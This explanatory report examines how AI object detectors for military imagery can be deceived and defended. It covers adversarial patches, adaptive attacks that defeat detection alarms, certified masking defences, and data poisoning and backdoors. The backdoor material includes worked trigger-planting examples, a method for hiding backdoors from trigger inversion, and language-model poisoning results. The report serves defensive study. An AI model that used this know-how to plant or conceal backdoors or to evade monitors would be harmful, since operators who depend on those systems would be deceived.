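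An alarm like this also goes off when an image is unusual for innocent reasons, such as the first snow of the winter. That can be useful, because the object detector may also be unreliable in snow, but the alarm doesn't indicate whether an enemy or the weather set it off.

Another kind of alarm compares the model's answer for the original image with its answer for a slightly blurred or compressed copy, and goes off if the two differ a lot. A truck should still look like a truck in the copy, but the blurring or compression may remove a delicate pattern of pixel changes and so correct the wrong answer it caused.

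Comparing a model's scores before and after blurring or compressing an image works less well on printed patches. Attackers make these patches smooth so that the pattern survives a blurry camera, and a smooth pattern also survives compression, as Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARMOR*. False alarms are also a problem. A launcher under netting that scored 0.34 in the original image may score almost nothing after blurring, even though nobody had tampered with the image.

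### Covering the suspicious part

A patch occupies one area, so software can try to find that area, black it out and run the object detector on the rest. Some programs use a model trained on examples of patches. Others search for regions that have unusually dense detail or compress differently from their surroundings. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes a shortage of shared patch images for testing such programs, which makes their results hard to compare.

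Even when software finds and covers a patch, an object detector may still miss the object. Wang and colleagues show an aerial picture of two cars with patches on their roofs. A program called PAD found only one of the patches, and the researchers suspect that cluttered areas such as building sites made the smooth patches look normal by comparison. PAD covered the patch it found with a black square, but the object detector still missed that car, perhaps because the square also hid the roof.

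### Training on attacked images

Developers can also prepare the model itself, through what they call adversarial training. In the notation used for attacks, where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the loss, they solve

minimise, over the model's settings θ, the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where the maximum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. In practice, a program attacks each training image, the developers adjust the model to answer the attacked version correctly, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

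A model trained on manipulated images does not flag them, and it learns to resist only the kinds of manipulation included in its training. It also tends to do worse on ordinary images, by up to 20 per cent according to Wang and colleagues. They tried this training on a few hundred aerial images but left out the results because the training was so unstable.

### When the attacker knows about the alarm

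Developers can easily test a detector on attacks made by someone who didn't know it existed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven then-recent papers more rigorously. They considered attackers who didn't know there was a detector, attackers who knew its type, and attackers who had a full copy of it.

One of the alarms used a second model to label images as natural or manipulated. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98 per cent of attacks by someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then joined the classifier and the alarm into a single function, with "manipulated" as one more possible answer, and solved roughly this problem:

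minimise ‖δ‖² + c × ℓ(x + δ).

The first term measures the size of the change. The second, ℓ, is large when the joint system answers "manipulated" or gives any label other than the false one the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The search succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger than those needed to attack the unprotected classifier.

Researchers defeated all ten alarms they tested. When the attacker had a full copy of the alarm, five gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple pictures. Some performed poorly even against an attacker who did not know an alarm was in use. On small colour photographs, alarms based on a second model had to flag 40 per cent of ordinary images to catch 70 per cent of manipulated ones.

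An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker has an advantage because the developer chooses the defence first, and the attacker can then search for an input that gets past it. Many later defences failed against adaptive attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that these attacks substantially bypassed existing patch defences. In tests on language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against defences meant to stop planted instructions, while adaptive attacks beat two of those defences more than 95 per cent of the time.

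A few patch defences performed better in the 2025 comparison, notably PAD and one that relies on randomness. Both make it difficult for an attacker to calculate which change to the patch would help, but a better method of calculation could remove this advantage. PAD also did badly in Wang and colleagues' aerial test, against a patch not designed to beat it.

An enemy may not know which detector an agency uses, so secrecy gives some protection. Relying on secrecy would be risky, because Carlini and Wagner also evaded detectors by training their own copies and attacking those.

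### Why a reliable alarm would be so surprising

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a reliable detector of attacked images would also make it possible to label those images correctly, which researchers have found very difficult.

Suppose a program either labels an image or rejects it as manipulated. The program is robust at distance ε for an image if it labels the untouched version correctly and, after any change of size up to ε, either rejects the altered image or still labels it correctly. Tramèr showed how to turn this program into a classifier that always gives a label, and gives the correct one for that image after any change of size up to ε/2.

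The classifier first runs the program on the image it receives. If the program gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the program rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the program accepts, and returns the label the program gives that image.

To see why this works, call the original image x and the attacked one x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the program accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the program rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the program accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ first, but then

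d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance between two images. The program accepted x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so its label must be right.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a radio operator sends every 0 as 000 and every 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because all three must change to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the valid message that differs from the received one in fewer digits.

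Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published alarms. For 12, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One alarm's results, for example, implied 75 per cent accuracy against attacks of a size at which the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. Another paper claimed success against changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace a 3 with an 8. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, so their claims were probably wrong. Other researchers had already broken several of the alarms.

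The theorem doesn't prove that reliable alarms are impossible. People easily label slightly altered pictures correctly, so a robust classifier is presumably possible. An alarm is also somewhat easier to build than a classifier, because it can cover changes twice as large. Turning an alarm into a classifier requires a search through all nearby images, which would take far too long in practice, so somebody might build a usable alarm without gaining a usable classifier. Tramèr doubts that this possibility matters much, since robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power.

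The proof also doesn't cover patches. It relies on two small changes adding up to one change at most twice as large, but two patches in different corners of a picture don't add up to one patch of similar size. The theorem also doesn't restrict checks that use information from outside the image, such as a radar picture of the same yard.

### ARMOR and a side street

Wang and colleagues' own defence, ARMOR, is a way to train an object detector for aerial images when few labelled examples exist. During training, they black out everything outside the labelled boxes, so the model can't rely on the background, and place squares of random pixels on the cars, so it learns to recognise a car with part of its roof covered. In a final phase, they mix ordinary images back in. Without this phase, the model detected many cars that weren't there, apparently because it had learned to treat anything that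 wasn't black as a car.

The main test, published in August 2026, used 843 video frames from earlier roof-patch experiments by Du, Chen and colleagues, 780 for training and 63 for testing. All the frames came from one fixed camera above a side street. For this test, the researchers digitally added two kinds of roof patch. The first was made to attack the original model, by an attacker who didn't know about any defence. The second was "defence-aware", which for ARMOR meant that the attacker had access to the trained model and the training method.

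| Average score for cars | Rival defences and ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.91–0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch made without knowledge of the defence | 0.31–0.48 | 0.73 |
| Defence-aware patch | 0.14–0.30 | 0.62 |

The rival defences faced an easier version of the defence-aware test than ARMOR did, because the patch used against them targeted the retrained model they were all built on and ignored whatever each defence added. A patch made for each rival would probably have lowered its score further, so ARMOR's lead is unlikely to come from unfair testing.

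ARMOR's lead is still less impressive than it looks in the table. Its average of 0.62 is above the usual threshold of 0.5, but individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the cars would have fallen below the threshold. The researchers also tried five variations of the attack, and the strongest brought ARMOR's average down to 0.48.

Under the defence-aware patch, the ordinary retrained model gave cars an average score of only 0.14, but it still scored them higher than nearly everything else in the picture. Its average precision was 0.95 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. Lowering the threshold would therefore probably have recovered most of the cars on this street without many false reports. An agency couldn't count on that when searching a whole province, where far more background objects could score above a low threshold.

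With only 63 images, a defence's true failure rate could be nearly 5 per cent even if it had worked on all of them and the images were independent. They weren't independent, because they came from the same video, and some of the same parked cars may appear in both training and testing.

ARMOR also did better than ordinary retraining in other tests. It scored 0.71 against 0.43 on 541 drone images of a busy car park under the defence-aware patch, and 0.75 against 0.38 when real cars in the side street carried printed patches made without knowledge of the defence. It did worse than the other models on unpatched toy cars blurred by motion, which suggests that it may have trouble with vehicles that look different from those in its training data.

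ARMOR is good evidence that changes to training that take few resources can make a patch less effective from low heights. But the trained detector draws a box around a patched car as it would around any other, so the analyst gets no sign that an enemy is experimenting with patches.

### Guarantees against patches

Developers of certified defences try to prove that no patch below a stated size can change the software's answer, so that they don't have to counter each new attack. The best-known method, double masking, comes from *PatchCleanser* (2021). *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to road signs, using 36 square masks.

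The software covers part of the picture with one mask at a time and runs the classifier on each of the 36 versions. The masks overlap enough that at least one of them completely covers any patch within the size limit. If all the answers agree, the software returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each version that disagrees with the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If one of these versions gives the same answer under every second mask, the software returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

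Suppose the classifier labels the original picture correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the first masks covers the patch completely, so the classifier labels that masked picture correctly whichever second mask is added. If a first mask leaves the patch visible, the classifier may give a wrong label, but one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label. No wrong label can therefore persist under every second mask, so the software returns the correct label whatever the patch looks like.

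Developers check whether a test picture has this guarantee by trying every mask on its own and every pair of masks, which takes 666 runs of the classifier. The share of pictures that pass is the certified accuracy. A picture that fails has no guarantee, though it may still be hard to attack.

| Defence and task | Largest patch, as a share of the picture | Right on ordinary pictures | Guaranteed right |
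|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, photographs in 1,000 categories | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, same task | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE, same task | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Double masking with special training, road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports the PatchCleanser figures, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports those for PatchCURE, a later and more efficient design. These defences can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly. The model used for PatchCleanser's result is right 84.8 per cent of the time without the defence, less than one percentage point more than with it.

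*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent against patches covering 2 per cent of the image, with only one round of masking. The claim looks doubtful because of the paper's voting rule, under which the correct label wins if it appears exactly as many times as there are masks covering the patch. If an attacker let one more masked version of the image produce the correct label, the decision would go to a majority vote, and the versions still showing the patch could outvote the others.

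Masking's main weakness is that it can hide the detail that identifies an object. With a normally trained classifier, Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8 per cent of road signs, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the number. Against real patches, the defence made that classifier slightly less accurate. Training on masked signs raised the certified share to 60 per cent. A military version could have the same problem with a launcher that differs from a fuel truck only in the shape of its load.

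The guarantees are also much weaker for software that has to find objects as well as name them. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) split each picture along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, ran an object detector on the part to each side of every line, and combined the results. Any small enough patch lies wholly outside some of those parts. On everyday photographs, this lowered average precision by only about one point. But when a patch covering 1 per cent of the picture could lie on the object itself, they could guarantee detection of only 12 to 27 per cent of objects, and the guarantee was only that some box would overlap the object.

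Satellite images would probably be harder still. In a tile of 512 by 512 pixels, at 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch covering 1 per cent of the image would be about 29 times the size of a car. Such a patch could hide the car completely, leaving nothing for software to find, so a useful guarantee would have to concern patches of perhaps ten pixels. ObjectSeeker's 30 lines would be about 17 pixels apart, so a mask that removed a patch that small from a car's roof would usually leave no more than the bonnet or the boot, a few pixels long.

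An analyst may also receive an image that already has a patch on it. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking methods can't certify such images, even when they recover the right label. MRCert, which uses up to four masks at once, can certify some of them. It certified 35 per cent of images altered by a real attack when the patch covered 0.5 per cent of the picture, and 25 per cent when it covered 2 per cent. An agency could then act automatically on certified answers and send the rest to people, provided the enemy used a single patch within the size limit.

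Computing time is another drawback. MRCert took 34 hours to check a standard set of 50,000 pictures on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. At that speed, it would take about 8,500 such processors running continuously to check the roughly 300 million tiles in each day of Vantor's imagery.

### Ten manipulated images in a million

The rarity that makes launchers hard to find also makes alarms for manipulated images unreliable, and manipulated images may be rarer than launchers. If 10 images in a million are manipulated, an alarm that catches 90 per cent of them and flags 1 per cent of ordinary images will catch nine and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

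Checking an alarm takes longer than confirming a truck, because the analyst has to look for an older image or another source. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 alarms would take more than 830 hours. If analysts dismissed 30 per cent of the real alarms, as searchers did in the experiments on rare targets, they would catch only about six of the nine.

DetectorGuard, an earlier patch defence that raises alarms, had a higher false-alarm rate than the 1 per cent in the example. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it flagged between 1.4 and 5.2 per cent of ordinary photographs, or 14,000 to 52,000 per million. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

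Nobody outside the agencies knows how often enemies manipulate imagery, and the number of alarms wouldn't reveal it. If ordinary images set off alarms independently of one another, a count of 10,000 would vary by chance by about 100 from one batch of a million images to the next, so nine extra alarms from manipulated images would go unnoticed. An enemy who learned what sets off the alarm could also trigger thousands more by laying out patterned tarpaulins.

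An agency can keep the number of false alarms manageable by running the alarm only on images that someone is about to act on. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 images of proposed targets would produce ten false alarms, which one person could check in less than an hour. This helps against manipulation that creates a false target, but not against a patch that hides a launcher, because nobody proposes a target that the software never reported.

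### Which kinds of deception could an alarm catch?

Alarms are most useful against known attacks. If an enemy copies a published patch, a model trained on examples of it will probably recognise it. This can work well on simple pictures, as Carlini and Wagner's 98 per cent result shows. It also forces attackers to spend time designing something new. Comparable public results for military imagery are hard to find, so an agency would have to measure both rates on its own images.

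No alarm has a record that would justify relying on it against a new attack by someone who has studied the defence. Certified defences give a guarantee, but only against one small patch and only for some images. At present, an agency probably gets more protection from the difficulty of making a printed pattern work when seen from a high-flying aircraft than from any alarm. An intruder who can alter stored files doesn't face that difficulty.

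None of these methods can detect ordinary decoys. A photograph of a wooden rocket launcher accurately records the scene, so it contains no change δ to detect and no patch to mask. The builders also did their best to make the launcher look ordinary, so an alarm can work as designed and still stay silent. Developers could train an object detector to tell known decoys from real launchers, perhaps by the lack of wheel tracks, but the enemy could then make tracks by driving a truck past each decoy.

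## Can tampering with training data or models be found?

Tampering with a model's training does its damage before an armed force starts using the model, whereas a decoy or a painted pattern has to deceive the software when the camera sees it. Data poisoning corrupts the training examples so that the model behaves wrongly. It can make the model worse at everything, which testers will probably notice. It can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger the attacker chose appears.

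Suppose a developer has 10,000 training pictures of missile launchers, each labelled with a box around the launcher. An attacker adds a small yellow square to 300 of the launchers and deletes their boxes. The model learns to reproduce the labels, so it reports launchers except those with a yellow square. The developer's test pictures contain no yellow squares, so recall looks normal. When the enemy paints yellow squares on its launchers, the model stops reporting them.

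A detector for manipulated images may not help against a trigger planted during training. The trigger can be as plain as a painted square because the model has learned to respond to it, whereas a patch optimised against an untampered model needs an intricate pattern.

### What a planted trigger can do

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began TrojAI, a programme on backdoors, in 2020. Its testers built 19,264 models, planted backdoors in about half of them and challenged research teams to identify which ones had them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

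The testers planted triggers in object detectors to remove a box, add a false one, move a box or change its label. In one picture of several zebras, the detector missed the zebra with a patch on it and found all the others. Other triggers sat in the background and affected every object of a class. In another picture, a trigger on a roundabout, where it could pass for public art, made the detector misplace the box for a single object. For a targeting cell, a moved box could be as harmful as a missing one, because it would give the wrong coordinates for a real vehicle.

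The testers also made triggers that worked only in one colour, in one position or on one class of object, so a buyer who tried a red square in the wrong corner of the picture would see nothing unusual.

### Four ways in

Public imagery is the training data most exposed to tampering. The pictures in large training collections are often spread over many websites, and developers download them from those sites. According to Reese and colleagues, a researcher explained at a 2023 security conference that an attacker could buy the expired address of one of these sites and replace its pictures. Developers who still trusted the address would download the replacements.

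Labelling gives an attacker control over what the model learns from each picture. An employee of a labelling contractor could delete the boxes that mark objects without breaking into any system. In the closest reported case, which is from another industry, a Chinese news outlet said that an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had sabotaged model training by altering code.

Pretrained models, which developers download and adapt, can already contain a backdoor. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers published a tampered language model under a name close to the real publisher's. The security company Wiz also found weaknesses in Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, that let it access other customers' private models.

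An enemy can influence training data collected on the battlefield without access to the developer. When the American cell supporting Ukraine retrained its models overnight on pictures of a Russian column, Russia had in effect supplied the training scenes. An army that expected this could paint a white cross on every decoy. Analysts who recognised the decoys would label them correctly, and the model might learn that a white cross means "decoy". The army could then paint crosses on its real launchers so that the model would classify them as decoys. This attack is hypothetical, and it would fail if the analysts didn't recognise the decoys or the model learned to distinguish them by some other feature. But checking the labels wouldn't expose it, because every label would be correct.

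### AutoDetect and the military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested an attack and a defence on pictures of military vehicles. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, then poisoned the data with an existing attack, BadDet. BadDet pastes a small patch into some training pictures and relabels the objects in them as military trucks. If the attack works, the trained model will label any vehicle a military truck when the patch is in view.

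The attack needed a great deal of poisoned data. With 20 per cent of the pictures poisoned, it succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. With 40 per cent poisoned, it succeeded up to 52 per cent of the time, but the model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on ordinary pictures fell from 94 to 72 out of 100. Any competent test would reveal a drop that large. In many cases, the models mislabelled vehicles in clean pictures about as often as in pictures with the patch. The wrong labels seem to have caused more of the errors than the patch did, so the attack was closer to crude sabotage than to a hidden backdoor.

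AutoDetect looks for the patches in the training pictures before anyone trains a detector on them. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the error at each pixel, averages it over every square of 25 by 25 pixels, and scores the picture by its worst square:

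score = max over all squares S of (average error in S).

It then compares this score with the errors for a small set of known clean pictures and flags the picture if its score is unusually high. For the military vehicles, 99 clean pictures were enough.

The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen poisoned picture above a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring would get 0.5.

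| Method | Everyday photographs (MS COCO) | Everyday photographs (VOC2007) | Military and civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | Not tested |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

PAD is the patch-finding program that missed one of two patched cars in an aerial picture. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where pictures of the same product look nearly identical, which probably explains why it did so badly on varied scenes. The figures for TRACE come from its developers' own tests. TRACE needs access to the trained model, while AutoDetect needs only the pictures.

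AutoDetect does much worse on small patches. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels fills only 16 per cent of a 25-by-25 square, so the ordinary pixels around it dilute the error, and the score fell to 0.503, no better than guessing. Shrinking the squares to 10 by 10 pixels raised the score only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter, but in their own results the most successful attack with 30 per cent of the data poisoned used a 10-pixel patch and worked 39 per cent of the time.

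Low-contrast patches were also harder to find, and an attacker who knew about AutoDetect could choose one. The team didn't test against such an attacker, and it didn't print any patches and photograph them outdoors. Most of its vehicle pictures were taken from the ground, so the results may not carry over to drones and satellites. AutoDetect also examines only the pixels, so it would miss a contractor who deleted the boxes around launchers but left the pictures unchanged.

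False alarms matter less here than they do during an operation. On one of the sets of everyday photographs, AutoDetect was right 95 per cent of the time. If its error rate were the same for poisoned and clean pictures, then in a set of 100,000 pictures with 100 poisoned, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000. A developer could discard every flagged picture and lose only about 5 per cent of the data. But the discarded pictures might include the most unusual ones, such as the first photographs of zebra-striped trucks, which the model most needs to learn from.

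### How few poisoned examples are enough?

People can also check a random sample of the training data. If a share q of the examples is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n examples contains none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 30 per cent of the training pictures are poisoned, a random sample of ten has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned picture. If only 0.1 per cent are poisoned, the sample needs about 3,000 pictures for a 95 per cent chance, and the person checking still has to recognise the poisoned picture.

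Research on language models suggests that the share of training data an attacker needs to poison can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A successful attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of size, so the share needed in the largest dataset was about 43 times smaller than in the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used later to adapt a finished model.

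This is a problem for anyone relying on a dataset's size to dilute an attack. But Souly and colleagues tested the kind of model that answers questions about detections in Maven, not object detectors. BadDet needed hundreds of poisoned pictures in a set of 1,456, which suggests that detectors may be harder to poison, but it is only one attack, and a more careful one might need far fewer.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

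An agency that buys a model may never see the training data. It can still search for a trigger by working backwards from the model, a method called trigger inversion. For each pair of classes, such as "launcher" and "truck", a program looks for a small pattern p that makes the model give the wrong label:

minimise L(f(x with p), wrong label) + λ × size of p.

The first term is small when pasting p into ordinary pictures x makes the model f produce the wrong label, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patterns. In a clean model, it usually takes a large pattern to make the model label a launcher as a truck, so if a tiny pattern is enough, someone may have planted it.

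This search is slow for object detectors because each picture contains many possible boxes. Older programs took about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University developed ODSCAN, which tries all the boxes briefly and then concentrates on the most promising ones. This cuts the time to a few hundred seconds. In TrojAI's two rounds on object detectors, the Purdue team's programs scored 0.96 and 0.93 on the same scale as AutoDetect, but here the comparison was between tampered and clean models. The second round was harder because it used more kinds of models and pictures.

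ODSCAN correctly classified 94 per cent of 594 models, about half of which had been tampered with. An agency that adopted 50 clean models a year might therefore see about three false alarms, few enough for specialists to investigate. The specialists would have trouble telling whether some of these models had been tampered with, because clean models have weaknesses too. A model trained on images of cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and a search can find a small patch that causes errors in a model nobody has tampered with. As with the outdated record at Minab, the mistake can do the same harm whether or not anyone intended it, so the agency would have reason to fix the model either way.

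Attackers can also design backdoors to evade this search. Most inversion programs look for a trigger by following how the model's answer changes as a trial pattern gets closer to it. One TrojAI team developed a training method called GRASP that removes this clue. The backdoor still worked, and the programs missed it.

Weak backdoors can also be harder to detect. Four teams' detection programs had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on language models that answered questions about a text, weaker triggers made little difference. A trigger that hides a launcher in only a third of pictures might be worth having against a satellite that passes once, but it would be of limited use against drone video, which shows the launcher in hundreds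 of frames.

### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A program computes statistics on the weights of many clean and tampered models and learns to tell them apart. This is quick but works less well on large models. It works best when the agency has the original public model and can see exactly what a supplier changed.

A third approach is to monitor the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. Reese and colleagues report that a simple classifier using language models' activations recognised triggered inputs almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.998, when the planted response came immediately after the trigger. The score fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. But such a classifier has to learn from examples that contain the trigger, which an agency examining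 an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

Another team avoided that problem for models that classify road signs. Its program compares the model's activations for a new picture with those for 300 ordinary pictures and corrects them if they look wrong. This reduced the success rate of planted triggers to 7 per cent, while the models stayed about 96 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures. However, the program had learned from 288 other road-sign models, half of them with known backdoors, and few agencies have a comparable collection of tampered launcher detectors.

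### Can retraining remove a backdoor?

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further on trusted pictures. This may not be enough, since the first published image backdoors could survive when developers adapted the model to a new task. A method called SEAM first trains the model on clean pictures with random labels, to make it lose both the backdoor and its ability to do its original task. It then retrains the model on that task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

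SEAM did well in its developers' tests, but Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of planted behaviour an unsolved problem. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether the behaviour is gone. On one version of TrojAI's leaderboard for repairing language models, the planted behaviour still appeared about 66 per cent of the time after the top-ranked repair.

Training a new model from scratch on verified data would avoid an inherited backdoor, but it requires far more trusted pictures than most military projects have, which is why developers download pretrained models.

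### What SABER tests

Nearly all of these results come from laboratories. The Pentagon's DARPA set up the SABER programme to find out what attacks can do to military systems in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) reports that in earlier demonstrations, researchers mostly had complete control over the data and could see inside the model.

DARPA's SABER is building a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Its interests include data poisoning, physical patches and model theft. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The attackers must consider several sensors at once. They also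 receive different amounts of information about each system, which should help show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge.

AFCEA reported a plan for four months of preparation followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. DARPA has described the programme but has apparently published no results. The programme concerns autonomous vehicles that the military could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, so its findings may have little relevance to software that searches satellite images in a data centre.

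### Has anyone poisoned a military system?

No confirmed case of poisoning in a fielded military system appears to be public. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers outside research. People have also tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Criminals have uploaded models that run malicious code on the computer that opens them, but this is ordinary malware, which doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

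The lack of known cases is weak evidence that military models have not been tampered with. According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said that no well-developed capability exists for checking AI systems already in use on the battlefield. An enemy who had planted a backdoor would also have good reason not to trigger it until a war made it worth revealing.

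## Can comparing sensors and tracing sources expose deception?

A photograph of a wooden decoy rocket launcher can pass every test of the image and the AI model, because nobody has tampered with either. To expose the decoy, an analyst needs evidence the decoy's builder didn't control, such as a reading from another kind of sensor or a record of where a picture came from and who has handled it.

### One aircraft, five kinds of evidence

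Suppose a satellite photograph shows a fighter jet on an airfield that the enemy hardly uses, and analysts suspect it is an inflatable copy. A copy needs only the right shape and colours to pass in a photograph. Other sensors respond to temperature or material, so the builder has to match those too in order to fool them.

| Evidence | Real jet | Simple inflatable copy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
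| Optical image | Right shape and markings, often with oil stains and service vehicles nearby | Right shape and markings, perhaps with ropes or sagging edges | Ropes are too thin to see in most satellite images |
| Infrared image | Warm engines after a flight; fuel in the wings that cools slowly after sunset | A thin skin that cools quickly | A real jet with empty tanks stores little heat, and a heater can warm a copy |
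| Radar image | A pattern of bright points from the air intakes, wings and tail | A faint echo, because radar passes through most fabric | Metal reflectors can brighten a copy |
| Movement over several days | Leaves, returns and parks in slightly different places | Stays put | A broken jet also stays put, and a crew can drag a copy around |
| Intercepted signals | Radio and radar transmissions around each flight | None | A real crew can keep silent, and a transmitter beside a copy can imitate one |

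Corner reflectors can easily make a decoy jet bright on radar, but imitating a real jet's whole radar pattern is harder because the pattern changes with the viewing angle. In June 2026 the Danish armed forces tested decoys, including metal ones that imitate real echoes, against the Finnish company ICEYE's radar satellites. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* credits image quality, repeated views from different angles and trained recognition software for the company's ability to tell decoys from real targets. ICEYE sells these services and gives no detection rates.

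Some satellites also record light in many narrow bands, which can reveal what an object is made of. Defense One's *Potemkin Jets Unlikely To Fool US Satellites* (2016) reported that such images could make it easy to tell a balloon from a real jet. But Mönch's *Inflatable Decoys Featuring Thermal, IR and Radar Signatures* describes inflatable tanks and helicopters that manufacturers sell with built-in heat and radar signatures.

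The images also have to be taken close together in time. If the photograph was taken at noon and the radar image at midnight, a crew could have towed the real jet away in between and left a copy in its place.

### Multiplying the evidence

Analysts can combine these readings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Each reading has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the chance of getting that reading from a real jet divided by the chance of getting it from a false one. If the sensors' errors are independent,

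odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Suppose analysts think the enemy has three copies for every real jet in the area, so the odds that this one is real start at 1 to 3. The optical image favours "real" by 20 to 1, which raises the odds to 20 to 3, a probability of 87 per cent. A thermal image taken after sunset then favours "false" by 20 to 1. The two ratios cancel out, and the odds return to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.

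The analyst is back at the starting odds, but the conflict between the images is a reason to doubt the ratios. If each sensor is wrong once in 21 cases, this combination should occur less than 5 per cent of the time (20/21 × 1/21), whether the jet is real or false. The optical ratio may come from tests on crude decoys, while this enemy builds excellent ones. In that case the photograph is almost no help, and the odds should be about 1 to 60. Or the jet may be real with empty tanks, so that the thermal image deserves little weight and the odds are nearer 20 to 3.

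Software that displays only "25 per cent" hides this conflict. It should send the case to a person, along with both images.

Opposite sensor readings can differ in how strongly they count as evidence. If 30 per cent of real parked jets and 2 per cent of decoys have warm engines, a warm engine favours a real jet by 15 to 1, but a cold engine favours a decoy by only 1.4 to 1.

### When three reports have one source

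The multiplication goes wrong when sources share a flaw. Suppose the odds that a launcher is real start at 1 to 10, and three reports each favour "real" by 10 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99 per cent. But if all three reports describe the same satellite image, the second and third would have agreed with the first whether or not the launcher was real. The correct ratio for the second report is

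P(second report | first report, real) ÷ P(second report | first report, false),

which is 1 if the second simply repeats the first. The same goes for the third, so the odds are really 1 to 1.

Sources that appear independent can share a supplier. Early in the Iran war, the German magazine Der Spiegel removed several pictures that were very likely AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The pictures came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through a French agency. The same supply problem affected Die Zeit, Stern and other outlets, so readers could have found matching pictures in several respected publications that all came from one supplier.

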